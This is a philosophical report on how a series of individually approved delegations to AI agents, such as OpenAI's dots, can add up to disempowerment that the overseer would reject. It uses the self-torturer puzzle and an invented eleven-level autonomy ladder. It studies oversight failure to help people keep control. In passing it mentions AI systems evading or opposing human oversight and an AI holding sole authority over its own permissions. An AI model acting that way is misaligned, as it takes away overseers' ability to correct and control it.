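# Can a series of individually approved AI delegations add up to an outcome nobody endorses?

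## The question, and a puzzle about small steps

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person instead of only answering questions. One example is Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026 as part of ChatGPT. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and since 2 December they have come with the $20-a-month subscription, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

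People rarely hand over this kind of work all at once. A user might connect an email account first, then a calendar, and some weeks later a payment card. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot, OpenAI's personal AI agent, notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Hardly anyone would object to that approval. After a few successful refunds, the user might let the dot file such requests without asking, and later let it choose the shop as well. Each of these permissions is a delegation, because it lets an AI system decide or act where a person did before. Whoever grants or refuses it is the overseer, whether one user or a government department. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has larger delegations than refunds in mind. He compared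 giving work to a dot with giving it to a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

Can a series of approvals, each reasonable at the time, lead to a loss of control that the overseer would have refused if asked to approve it all at the start? This kind of worry is older than AI agents, and philosophers call it a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines it as a case where a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly, although each choice seems to serve them perfectly well.

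### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a medical device that passes an electric current through the wearer's body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next because the steps are so small. A man Quinn calls the self-torturer agrees to wear the device, with the dial starting at 0. At the beginning of each week he may try out different settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one setting, earning $10,000 for each advance. He may never turn the dial back.

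In the first week the choice looks easy, because setting 1 feels just like setting 0 and comes with $10,000. Each week after that, the next setting feels just like the one before it and brings another $10,000, so he keeps going. After a thousand weeks, a little over nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in terrible pain. By then he would "gladly relinquish his fortune and return to 0" (*The puzzle of the self-torturer*, 1994 reprint), but the terms of the deal don't allow it.

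White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, thinks a thousand steps that nobody can feel could add up to that much pain, because the current never stops. Pain that lasts for the rest of a long life can ruin it without being especially intense at any moment, and White assumes the man at setting 1,000 would return the full $10 million to be rid of the device.

The self-torturer knows what the high settings feel like, because the weekly trials let him try them before he has earned any money. His tastes stay the same throughout, and nobody deceives him. He just faces the same favourable comparison a thousand times. Quinn thought he should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

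The trouble lies in how his preferences fit together. Preferences are *transitive* if, for any three options x, y and z, a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on all the way up. If his preferences were transitive, he would therefore prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0. He doesn't. His preferences are *cyclic*, which means that they run in a loop. With "<" for "is less preferred than", the loop looks like this:

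0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0

A person with such preferences cannot rank the settings from best to worst, because any ranking would have to place setting 1,000 both above and below setting 0.

Preferences can loop even when every step is large enough to notice, as another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Jay can choose among three jobs, and he can easily see the differences between them. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, job B is somewhat stimulating and decently paid, and job C is dull and very well paid. He prefers A to B because the gap in pay is too small to make him give up the more interesting work, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. Yet he prefers C to A, because the gap in pay between those two is too large to ignore. The encyclopedia also cites experimental work, going back to a 1969 study by Tversky, which suggests that intransitive preferences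 like Jay's exist and may be quite common.

### A ladder with eleven levels

The same pattern can arise with delegation. Suppose an organisation can set the autonomy of its AI system at any of eleven levels. At level 0 people make every decision. At level 10 the system makes all of them and people can only watch. The organisation moves up one level at a time, and there is no way back down. Its overseer compares arrangements as follows:

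- If one arrangement is one, two or three levels above another, the overseer prefers the higher one. The time it saves is worth the bit of control it costs.
- If the gap is four levels or more, the overseer prefers the lower one. Too much control has gone for the saved time to make up for it.

Now suppose the overseer uses stepwise approval, judging each proposed delegation only against the arrangement in force just before it. When someone proposes level 1, the gap from level 0 is one, so the overseer approves. The gap from level 1 to level 2 is also one, so the overseer approves that too. The same is true of each later step, so after ten approvals the organisation is at level 10.

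The overseer prefers each of levels 0 to 6 to level 10, where the organisation has ended up, because they all lie at least four levels below it. Only levels 7, 8 and 9 look worse to the overseer than level 10. Levels 1, 2 and 3 were improvements on the starting point, but the overseer considers level 4 and every level above it worse than level 0. The last seven of the ten approvals therefore all led to arrangements that the overseer likes less than having no delegation at all. The procedure didn't reveal this because it never involved a comparison with level 0 after the first step.

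Theorists call this myopic choice, which means choosing at each step as if it were the last. White describes the corresponding error in Quinn's case as judging each setting solely against "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor". But if the organisation were at level 6 and a move to level 7 were the only change anyone would ever propose, the overseer would be right to approve it, given what the overseer wants. The decision becomes doubtful only when it is part of a series.

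The ladder is an invented example, and its sharp threshold at four levels is a simplification. A real overseer would have a grey area and would probably care more about some levels than others. These details matter little, because the result needs only that the overseer prefers each level to the one just below it and prefers the bottom to the top. The ladder shows that the outcome is possible without ignorance, bad luck or a misbehaving machine. Whether the people who oversee AI systems actually have such preferences is an empirical question, on which the ladder provides no evidence.

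Graded scales of autonomy exist outside thought experiments. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who proposed ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs approval. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. These scales classify arrangements without assuming which level anyone prefers or forbidding a move down.

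The rule against moving down is the harshest feature of the ladder, and current products don't share it. Users decide what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Such a right would help the overseer on the ladder less than one might expect if it only allowed moving down one level at a time. At level 10 the overseer prefers level 10 to level 9, so an overseer who still looked only one step ahead would never use the right. The overseer would have to drop at least four levels to reach anything better.

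A free return to level 0 would create a different problem. The overseer would gladly take it, then start climbing again because their preferences hadn't changed. Philosophers call a person who pays for each turn around such a loop a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade up. He begins with computer C and $100. After three trades, he has computer C again and $97.

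### Approving a step and endorsing a result

In this report, *approval* means an overseer's agreement to a single proposed delegation, while *endorsement* is a judgment about the outcome. An overseer endorses an outcome if, fully informed, they would choose it in a direct comparison with the other outcomes that were available, including the starting point. The overseer on the ladder approved the move to level 10 but does not endorse level 10.

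This definition is harder to apply to an overseer whose preferences loop, because no level on the ladder beats all ten others. Level 3, for instance, beats levels 0, 1 and 2 but loses to 4, 5 and 6. The overseer therefore can't decide which level to endorse from pairwise preferences alone, and would have to compare all eleven together and choose one. Level 10 would still be a poor choice, because it loses to seven of the other ten levels, including the starting point, and no level loses to more.

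*Disempowerment* is the loss of people's ability to steer outcomes or to take back what they have delegated. The first part of this definition is close to that of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which calls humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. An office that leaves its purchasing to an agent for a month, and could resume the work the next morning, has lost very little. It has lost much more if nobody there remembers how to do the purchasing, even if they can still switch the agent off.

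This can happen even if no AI system resists its overseers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems' judgement. A series of approvals could produce the passive kind, and people may keep giving approvals through the normal process while it happens. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many verification requests may eventually approve them by rule of thumb, without proper checks, and that a person can keep nominal authority over decisions without meaningful control of them.

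Somebody can also endorse disempowerment. A fully informed overseer might prefer level 10 to everything else, and would then endorse the loss of control. Such a case raises different moral questions.

Approving every step does not by itself amount to endorsing the result. In each of the ten approvals on the ladder, an overseer judges one level better than the level just below it. Endorsing level 10 requires, among other things, judging it better than level 0, and none of the approvals makes that comparison. It can be derived from the ten approvals only if the preferences are transitive, each comparison took in all the relevant downsides, and one overseer made all the comparisons with the same standards and abilities from bottom to top. If all these conditions hold, level 10 is preferred to every level below it, but if any of them fails, it may not be.

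### Four routes to a rejected result

The ladder was designed to illustrate the route in which preferences loop. This route is peculiar because more care at each step makes no difference. The overseer could know everything about the move from level 6 to level 7 and still be right to prefer level 7.

An overseer whose preferences are transitive can still go wrong by leaving small harms uncounted. Suppose each delegation brings a benefit worth 10 points and a visible harm of 6. It also does a hidden harm of 5 that nobody thinks worth writing down, such as giving staff a little less practice at the work. Each approval then looks like a gain of 4 but is really a loss of 1. After ten approvals, the overseer believes the organisation is 40 points ahead when it is 10 behind. Here better information *would* have helped, because the overseer would have rejected the first delegation.

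The overseer may also change. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later the driver follows the route turn by turn and could no longer work it out alone, although their goals have never changed. If asked then whether to keep using the assistant, the driver will naturally say yes, because driving without it has become much harder. The size of the loss therefore depends on the baseline. Oberman measures it against what the initial person could have attained without the assistant. Someone who used the later driver's situation instead might find no loss.

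Finally, many overseers may each decide on a part while nobody decides on the whole. A company's purchasing department might let an AI system choose suppliers, while personnel lets it screen applicants and finance lets it release payments. Each department may be right about its own work, but no one has considered whether a single system should do all three. Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar across whole societies, where the economy, culture and the state each come to rely less on people, and changes in one add to the pressure on the others.

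## The view that every step can be right and the result still wrong

Quinn thought that advising the self-torturer to adopt transitive preferences, which would let him rank the settings and pick the best one, missed the point. He thought practical rationality meant serving the preferences a person already has, so the question was how the man should act on his. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore sums up Quinn's argument by saying that telling the man to acquire new preferences "invites bad faith". Portmore adds that the man may be unable to change them.

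The man's preferences for more money and less pain aren't strange, either. Quinn thought most people resembled the man in one way or another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of eating, in which one more bite is pleasant and won't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will. The man isn't weak-willed, since in Quinn's story he can stop at any setting he chooses.

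Refusing the first step would keep him safe, but it is hard to justify. Portmore presents the difficulty as a contradiction. At setting 0 the man ought to advance, because he could take the money at setting 1 and stop there, which he prefers to staying at 0. The same reasoning applies at every later setting. But if he always does what he ought to do, he will continue to setting 1,000, which he likes less than setting 0, so he ought not to advance from 0. Similarly, an overseer who refused level 1 of the autonomy ladder for fear of reaching level 10 would avoid the worst outcome but give up levels 1, 2 and 3, all of which they prefer to level 0.

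### Why standard theory struggles

The philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, boil the puzzle down to three claims:

1. If the self-torturer faced any single pair of neighbouring settings in isolation, he would take the money and the higher setting.
2. At least one setting is so bad that he would rather be back at 0, and would pay extra to get there.
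3. These preferences are not irrational, whether one considers them singly or together.

Orthodox rational choice theory is inconsistent with the three claims taken together. It holds that a rational person's preferences fit a utility scale, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers more, and no such scale fits preferences that form a loop. We can simply stipulate a person who fits the first two claims, so defenders of the theory have to deny the third. Some do, arguing that at least one of the stepwise preferences rests on a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that such an argument could succeed in principle. But they reject the claim that the man is irrational merely because he breaks the theory's rules, since that doesn't explain what is wrong with wanting what he wants.

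Their version of the puzzle arises even when each step is large enough to feel. It seems just as reasonable to accept a slight increase in pain for a large sum, and still to prefer poverty to lasting agony. The puzzle also arises when the harm doesn't build up from one step to the next. Suppose each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation. The thousandth cigarette is then no more dangerous than the first, so a smoker whose preferences stay the same faces the same choice every time. Under orthodox theory, this smoker's only rational options seem to be smoking every cigarette or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman find that hard to believe, since surely someone can rationally smoke a few and quit before the total risk gets too high.

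Delegations to AI could also each be right and still add up to a wrong result. Suppose an overseer approves a hundred separate permissions for an AI system, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of an irreversible failure. Each permission might be worth its risk, and the hundredth request looks no riskier than the first. But the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, which the overseer might never have accepted as a single gamble.

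### The same offer, alone and in a series

Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at one of the device's middle settings. Researchers studying vitamin A offer him $100,000 to take one injection of a drug that will make his back worse by an amount too small for him to feel. Enough injections would leave him in so much pain that he would return all the money to be rid of it, but the researchers are trustworthy and want to give him only one. It seems clear that Barry may accept, and arguably he should.

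The self-torturer at that middle setting faces the same trade, since in this version of the puzzle he also earns $100,000 a step, but he will get more offers afterward. Tenenbaum and Raffman build this contrast into a principle they call *non-segmentation*. It says that a rational self-torturer must stop before the last setting when he faces the whole series, even though he must, or at least may, turn the dial when he faces any one of the choices alone. The overseer's move from level 6 to level 7 fits the same pattern. An adequate solution to the puzzle should accept both parts of the principle or explain why they seem so plausible. Orthodox theory can't accept both, because on that theory the right choice between two settings doesn't depend on whether other choices surround it.

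Knowing about the series also matters. In another of their cases, an amnesiac self-torturer forgets every earlier turn of the dial, attributes his pain to an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect further offers. He takes the money each time and ends up in agony. He seems unlucky rather than irrational, although the same choices would make the ordinary self-torturer irrational. An office that reviews AI permissions could reproduce his situation by giving each request to a new reviewer who isn't told about earlier approvals or later requests.

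Non-segmentation has some force even for people who think the dial has a best setting. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, grants for the sake of argument that it does, and imagines a person who starts at that setting and gets a single chance to go one setting higher for $10,000. The person knows that the higher setting is worse overall, but it is worse only in ways that seem insignificant, and better by $10,000, so taking the money might seem permissible. Budolfson suggests that this could rest on the principle that it is rational to prefer one option to another if it is significantly better in some respect and not significantly worse in any. Many approvals of AI systems could pass that test, such as a new permission that saves an hour a day and gives up no significant control. Budolfson notes that many people will reject the principle because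 a long series of insignificant losses can add up to something terrible. That objection counts against relying on the principle alone in a series of choices, but it is less clear what it shows about a single offer.

One could also accept the result and deny that anything has gone wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss Duncan MacIntosh's proposal that a person with looping preferences can rationally follow them from pair to pair. On this view, ending up somewhere the person would pay to leave is simply what such preferences produce. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer also has a view of the series as a whole. If he could choose one setting out of all of them, he would never choose the last. Someone who approves steps one at a time never has to choose among all the outcomes in this way.

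### Projects with no decisive moment

Tenenbaum and Raffman try to explain how a series can be wrong when no step in it is by using what they call *vague projects*, which have no exact point of completion and succeed or fail through a pattern of action over time. Their main example is writing a book. This takes many small acts of writing, and the writer could skip any one of them and still finish. The writer will often prefer to do something else, which is reasonable because one more minute of work matters so little. But a writer who did so every time would never finish the book.

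In one example, a writer working on a book is reading a newspaper on the porch on a Sunday afternoon. At about four o'clock the writer considers reading one more article, but goes back to work purely for the sake of the book. Looking back, the writer can see that the extra article would have made no difference. It doesn't follow that going back to work was a mistake, and it isn't irrational for the writer not to regret it.

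A writer who always reads the extra article and never finishes has failed to take the means to their own end, yet no single article caused the failure. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this *top-down irrationality*: a pattern of actions can be irrational although none of the actions in it is. They think the opposite assumption is common, though few philosophers state it openly. They quote one who does, Paul Weirich, who holds that swimming the English Channel is advisable only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are all the best thing to do at the time.

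They conclude from the possibility of top-down irrationality that one may sometimes pass up the locally best act, the act that would be best considering that moment alone. If the writer had to choose the locally best act every time, the writer would have to read the next article, and the one after that, and could not do what the book requires. Since rationality requires people to take the necessary means to their ends, it must at least permit the small acts that make up those means. This permission doesn't cover typing a few more pages while someone you love is in a burning building, or spending your last hours on a book you have no hope of finishing.

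On this account, the self-torturer has two vague projects, living relatively free of pain and having enough money. The first permits him to refuse an offer even though he prefers the higher setting, but if he refused every offer, he would fail in the second. He is rational if he stops somewhere that does acceptably well by both, and there need be no best place to stop. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, he also doesn't need to choose the place in advance. People who browse the web before writing an important memo, for example, usually stop in time without working out the last possible second to do so.

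### Is keeping control a vague project?

An overseer might have the project of keeping *meaningful human control*, which here means avoiding disempowerment. Tenenbaum and Raffman list conditions under which a vague project bears on a particular choice, and most of them hold if refusing a delegation counts as the relevant kind of act. One condition is that there are several occasions for such an act, which is true wherever proposals keep arriving. Another is that the project fails if the person never performs one. This is true on the ladder, where an overseer who never refuses ends up at level 10. Outside the ladder, it depends on how far the proposals would go. A small firm that buys one scheduling agent and wants nothing more could approve every proposal and remain in control.

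The next condition, that no particular refusal is necessary or sufficient for success, is harder to meet. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast the book with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. Nobody has to stop at any particular shop, but a person who has walked past six must stop at the seventh. If control ended at a definite point, say on reaching level 8, an overseer at level 7 would be like the person at the seventh shop, and approving the next step would plainly be a mistake. With only eleven levels, that is a real possibility. The condition is more plausible if each level consists of a hundred small permissions and if people disagree, as they probably would, about where control becomes too weak to be meaningful.

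Some delegations would settle the outcome on their own. Tenenbaum and Raffman allow for such decisive acts in a note, giving the example of a writer who jumps off a bridge and so ensures the book never gets written. Giving an AI system sole authority over its own permissions, with no way for people to withdraw it, might be a comparable delegation. An overseer could not defend it as one small step among many, and an ordinary review of the proposal ought to catch it.

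Finally, the person must know that these conditions hold. An overseer who doesn't know that more proposals are coming is in Barry's position and has no reason of this kind to refuse. So keeping control looks like a vague project when the overseer knows there will be many small delegations, but not when a single delegation gives control away.

The overseer may therefore refuse at many points and must refuse at some, but the account does not identify any particular proposal they have to turn down.

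### Good levels and terrible levels

Chrisoula Andreou, who has worked on the puzzle for two decades, offers a different account of what is wrong with the final setting, one that doesn't rest on the self-torturer liking it less than the setting he started from. Wherever he stops, he could have had another setting that he prefers. Andreou argues, in a passage quoted by Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, that it therefore seems ad hoc to insist that he must never end up with something he likes less than his starting point in particular.

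Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, distinguishes two ways of judging options. Relational judgements compare one option with another, as when the self-torturer prefers setting 7 to setting 6. Categorial judgements place an option in a class, such as great, good or terrible. The classes can have a clear order even when preferences between the options run in a loop. Andreou says a series of choices must avoid an "unnecessarily low appraisal category" (quoted in Budolfson), such as terrible when great options were available.

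The standard has to apply to the series as a whole. As Thoma explains, no single turn of the dial takes the man from a setting that is definitely good to one that is definitely only okay, because the boundaries between the classes are vague. If he applied the standard to one choice at a time, it would never clearly require him to stop. Andreou therefore rejects the idea that the requirements of rationality cover only what a person thinks and does at a single time.

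Suppose the overseer considers levels 0 to 3 good and levels 8 to 10 terrible, and is unsure about levels 4 to 7. No single approval moves directly from a good level to a terrible one, but an overseer who ends up at level 9 has still gone wrong by this standard, because good levels were available.

The overseer prefers the higher of two levels that are three apart, so if they called level 3 good and level 6 terrible, they would prefer a terrible level to a good one. Thoma would take such a mismatch as a sign that the preference or the classification is mistaken. To avoid it on the ladder, the overseer must be uncertain about at least three levels between the good ones and the terrible ones.

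Thoma thinks a rule based on preferences alone, without categories, could exclude the worst outcomes as long as it applied to the whole series. *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024) examines whether categories can do this in cases like Quinn's. Categories still have a practical attraction for an overseer, because it is often easier to say that an arrangement is unacceptable than to rank it among ten others.

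### A united group can do it too

Andreou argued in 2006 that a person or an entirely united collective can bring about its own ruin by following informed and understandable preferences, as long as those preferences are intransitive and each act does negligible harm. On this view, environmental damage doesn't require a conflict of interest, though people often explain it that way. In the usual explanation, each factory gains from polluting a river while its neighbours bear most of the harm, so each pollutes more than they would all like.

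Portmore gives an example with a single decision-maker, a government authority deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. Whatever number it considers, it would rather order one fewer, because one person's emissions hardly matter. Yet it would rather order everyone to cut than no one. If it started with everyone under orders and released one citizen at a time, it could approve every release and still end with no one under orders, which it considers worse than where it started.

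University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) still draws the comparison with climate policy, which it credits Andreou and others with noticing. It describes Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun, which brings some pleasure and, in normal circumstances, does no meaningful harm through the atmosphere. The article also points out that the reasons for choosing a particular number are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher or lower one. A government that capped AI autonomy at level 3 could face the same problem when someone asked for a slight exception.

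Andreou's argument shows that environmental damage can come about this way, not how much of it actually does, and conflicts of interest are plainly present in much of it. Still, the argument means that removing competition would not be enough to rule out a bad series of AI delegations. A company with no rivals, whose directors all wanted the same thing, could still reach level 10.

### What an audit of single approvals would find

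An auditor who checked each of the ladder's ten approvals, asking whether the new level was better than the last given what the overseer wanted, would find no fault in any of them.

If the organisation had stopped at level 3, its record would be just as clean, with three approvals instead of ten. So if the auditor checks only that each approval was sound by this test, they can't tell whether the organisation stopped in time or went far too far. They would have to compare the level it reached with the others that had been available. Even then, the auditor might be sure that level 10 was terrible without being able to name the approval that went wrong. Cancelling the latest one would only take the organisation back to level 9, which the overseer likes even less.

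An overseer who stops in time also has an awkward position to defend. Suppose they refuse the move from level 3 to level 4. The team that proposed it can fairly object that the move is no worse than the last three, which were all approved, and that the overseer would approve it if it were the only one. Tenenbaum and Raffman would reply that the overseer needn't find a defect in the proposal, just as the writer on the porch needn't find anything wrong with the next article. That may satisfy a private user deciding what an agent can do with their email. A public regulator would probably find it harder to refuse one applicant what it had just granted another if its only reason was that it had to stop somewhere.

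## The view that at least one approval must have been a mistake

Orthodox rational choice theorists would tell that auditor to check the approvals again. They hold that a coherent overseer who judged every step correctly could not end up at a level they like less than the one they started from. On this view, an overseer who likes level 10 less than level 0 must have got at least one of the ten comparisons wrong, even if nobody can say which.

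*Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) disputes Quinn's claim that, under standard theory, the self-torturer should turn the dial all the way up. Looping preferences are irrational under that theory, so he should reconsider them.

Suppose an overseer can put a single value on each level of the ladder. Each level adds 10 points of benefit, and the total loss from reduced control at level n is n² points. The step up to level n therefore adds n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 points of loss. The fifth step adds 9 points of loss and is worth taking, but the sixth adds 11, which is more than its benefit of 10, so approving it would be a mistake. A careful overseer stops at level 5, where the net value is 50 − 25 = 25 points.

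Suppose these costs come in pieces of 1 point each, such as a weekly report that nobody reads any more, or a supplier nobody in the office has ever phoned. A less careful overseer rounds anything that small to zero, so the sixth step and every step after it seem to bring 10 points of benefit at no cost. At level 10 the benefits and the costs both come to 100. The organisation has gained nothing from its ten approvals, because the first five were right but the last five were mistakes that cancelled out the earlier gains.

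Is the self-torturer making a mistake of this sort? Defenders of the orthodox theory have argued in several ways that he is.

### Differences nobody can feel

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that neighbouring settings differ in how painful they are, even though the man can't feel the difference. In their version, which Tenenbaum and Raffman recount, he tries the settings in various orders, describes each with phrases such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful", and then gets a record of how often he used each phrase. He might have called one setting slightly painful 96.3 per cent of the time and moderately painful 3.7 per cent of the time, and the next setting 96 and 4 per cent. It would be unreasonable for him to ignore this evidence. He should expect a little more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the money will stop making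 up for it.

Some neighbouring settings must differ in this way. If each setting had exactly the same record as the one before, setting 1,000 would have the same record as setting 0, where he feels no pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare him to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. The reading has to jump from 0 to 1 at some point, however slowly the charge rises.

He can also detect differences indirectly. In a 2011 blog post that shares Quinn's title, *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell imagines that setting 3 feels worse than setting 1 but no worse than setting 2. Setting 2 must then be more painful than setting 1, even if the man can't tell them apart. Quinn hoped to make the steps so small that even this test would fail. Tenenbaum and Raffman reject the orthodox solution, but they show that this is logically impossible if the man can tell the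 first setting from the last.

They also object that the man may care only about how he feels right now, and what he would say on other occasions doesn't change that. For the version in which he can feel each step slightly, Arntzenius and McCarthy answer that money matters less the more of it one has, so he will eventually prefer to avoid even a slight increase in pain. But he might be willing to give everything back before he reaches that point, and larger payments at the higher settings could postpone it further.

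The objection about present feelings is weaker when what is lost is control. If staff catch fewer of an AI system's errors than they did a year ago, the organisation has lost some control over the system, whether or not anyone noticed.

### A shortcut that misfires

Voorhoeve and Binmore think the self-torturer's preferences come from a common shortcut. People often compare two options one feature at a time, and ignore a feature on which the options are similar if they clearly differ on another. Jay's preferences among the three jobs fit this pattern, since he ignored pay until the gap became large.

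The overseer on the ladder follows the same procedure, ignoring the loss of control until the gap reaches four levels.

The shortcut saves effort and often does no harm. But when the psychologist Amos Tversky told his subjects that their choices had formed a loop, they typically thought they had made a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that the self-torturer should compare each setting with a distant one instead of with its neighbours. He might ask what payment would make staying at setting 0 as good as moving to setting 11 with its $110,000. If the answer is $60,000, and he would pay up to $50,000 to avoid setting 749 with its $7.49 million, then setting 11 is better than setting 749. This method gives every setting a number, so the resulting ranking can't loop.

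The baseline has to be far from the levels being compared, or the overseer will use the shortcut again. Levels 1 to 3 of the ladder are too close to level 0. The overseer could instead start from level 10 and ask how many hours of saved work they would give up to be at each lower level.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that a mental shortcut causes the self-torturer's predicament. People can often correct an ordinary bias once someone points it out, but we can understand his predicament and still not know which preference to change. Also, a shortcut can produce an error only if it estimates something, and his preferences between money and pain are supposed to be his basic attitudes, not estimates.

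That second reply protects only the overseer's judgement of how much it is worth to the organisation to be able to take back the purchasing within a day, which is closer to a basic attitude. Whether the staff could actually do so is a question of fact, and an overseer who relies on a shortcut can easily get it wrong.

### A heap with a blurred edge

Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. This is the paradox of the heap, or *sorites*. According to most theories of vagueness, some grain does make the difference, but either nothing settles which one or we can't know. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the claim that one more turn of the dial is always worth it is false in the same way.

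Elson first applies the idea to a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. Since one stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a mere pile, the shepherd keeps putting off the work and never starts. In Elson's precise version of the case, a cairn takes exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 points. Moving each stone takes half an hour and uses up leisure worth 4 points, and there are ten hours until dark. The shepherd should rest for two and a half hours and then build, for a net gain of 140 points. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, the best time to start is vague too, but never starting is still a mistake.

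In Elson's precise version of the self-torturer, the man's total utility rises until setting 10 and falls after it. In the vague version, a range of settings replaces the single peak. Below that range he would clearly do better to go on, and above it he has clearly gone too far. No setting within the range is clearly better than any other, and he is rational if he stops somewhere in it. Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied that the puzzle was just another version of the paradox of the heap, because at every step the man has to weigh extra pain against extra money. Elson replies that such comparisons can have borderline cases too.

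In practice, both sides tell the overseer to stop somewhere in a range without an exact best point. They disagree about what follows if the overseer goes too far. Elson holds that there was a level at which the overseer should have stopped, although its location may be unknowable or indeterminate, while Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that there needn't have been such a level.

Elson's model assumes that the utility of the money and the pain can be added into one total for each setting. That is a large assumption, because a person whose preferences really loop has no such totals. Elson also says that his view, like every other, still has a problem with steps the man can't perceive at all.

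### Averages and repeated gambles

Chappell makes a simpler argument in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016). If a hundred equal increases in pain are together not worth the money, then the average increase isn't worth its share either. If the first few are worth it, perhaps because money is most useful to someone who has little, then at least the hundredth is not. He therefore rejects the claim that every offer would be acceptable to the man on its own.

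His follow-up, *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), replaces the money with a short burst of euphoria each time the man turns the dial. Each burst is as good as the last, and each turn adds the same amount of lifelong pain. Since a thousand turns would clearly do him far more harm than good, Chappell concludes that even the first isn't worth it. On his account, the early turns in Quinn's story look attractive because money loses value as it accumulates.

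Chappell also objects to Tenenbaum and Raffman's idea that the man has a vague project of living relatively free of pain. If the borderline cases lie between 19 and 25 points of pain, it would be absurd to mind those six points more than the first nineteen just because "relatively free of pain" stops clearly applying there, since what matters is the pain itself.

Loss of control may be spread less evenly across the steps than pain is. If four people in an office know how to do the purchasing by hand, losing the last of them matters far more than losing the first. Chappell's averaging would still show that some step did more harm than good, provided each arrangement has a single overall value. But that step could be anywhere in the series, and later steps could be worthwhile, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the last approval was the mistake.

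Budolfson explains the orthodox answer with an example from environmental economics. The first units of pollution may do society more good than harm, but eventually another unit does more harm than good, and a well-designed pollution tax aims to stop pollution at that point. The self-torturer has the same kind of optimum. But Budolfson doubts that anyone could find it in advance, since nobody at setting 0 knows what it is like to live for years with that much pain and money. He advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed the optimum, and then stopping.

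This advice works well in the example with n² costs, because an overseer who notices the problem at level 6 has lost only one point compared with level 5. It works badly if a single step does most of the damage and can't be undone, because the overseer would discover the limit only after crossing it.

None of this deals with risks that stay the same from one approval to the next, as in the smoker example that Tenenbaum and Raffman used against Arntzenius and McCarthy. Suppose each delegation brings 6 points and carries an independent 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, and the organisation keeps its benefits whatever happens. Over 200 approvals, the chance of disaster is about 63 per cent. Many overseers would accept the first gamble but refuse all 200 as a package.

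Orthodox theory makes that combination hard to defend. If a disaster loses 1,000 points, each step has an expected loss of 5 for a gain of 6, so the overseer should approve it. But they should then approve the package too, since it brings 1,200 points of benefit against an expected loss of about 633. To reject the package, the overseer would have to put the loss from a disaster above roughly 1,900 points. Even the first step would then have an expected loss of more than 9 points, and they should refuse it. As long as the numbers stay constant, the overseer is in the smoker's position and can only approve every step or none.

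An orthodox overseer can avoid the all-or-nothing choice if each delegation brings less benefit than the one before, as will often happen if an organisation delegates its most tedious work first. But that depends on the work, and in some series every delegation may be equally beneficial.

### Looking ahead from the bottom of the ladder

So far the overseer has judged each step without asking what they will approve later. In foresighted choice, which the literature calls sophisticated choice, the overseer takes those later decisions into account. The usual method is *backward induction*, in which the overseer predicts what they would do at the last decision, uses that prediction to make the one before it, and continues back to the present.

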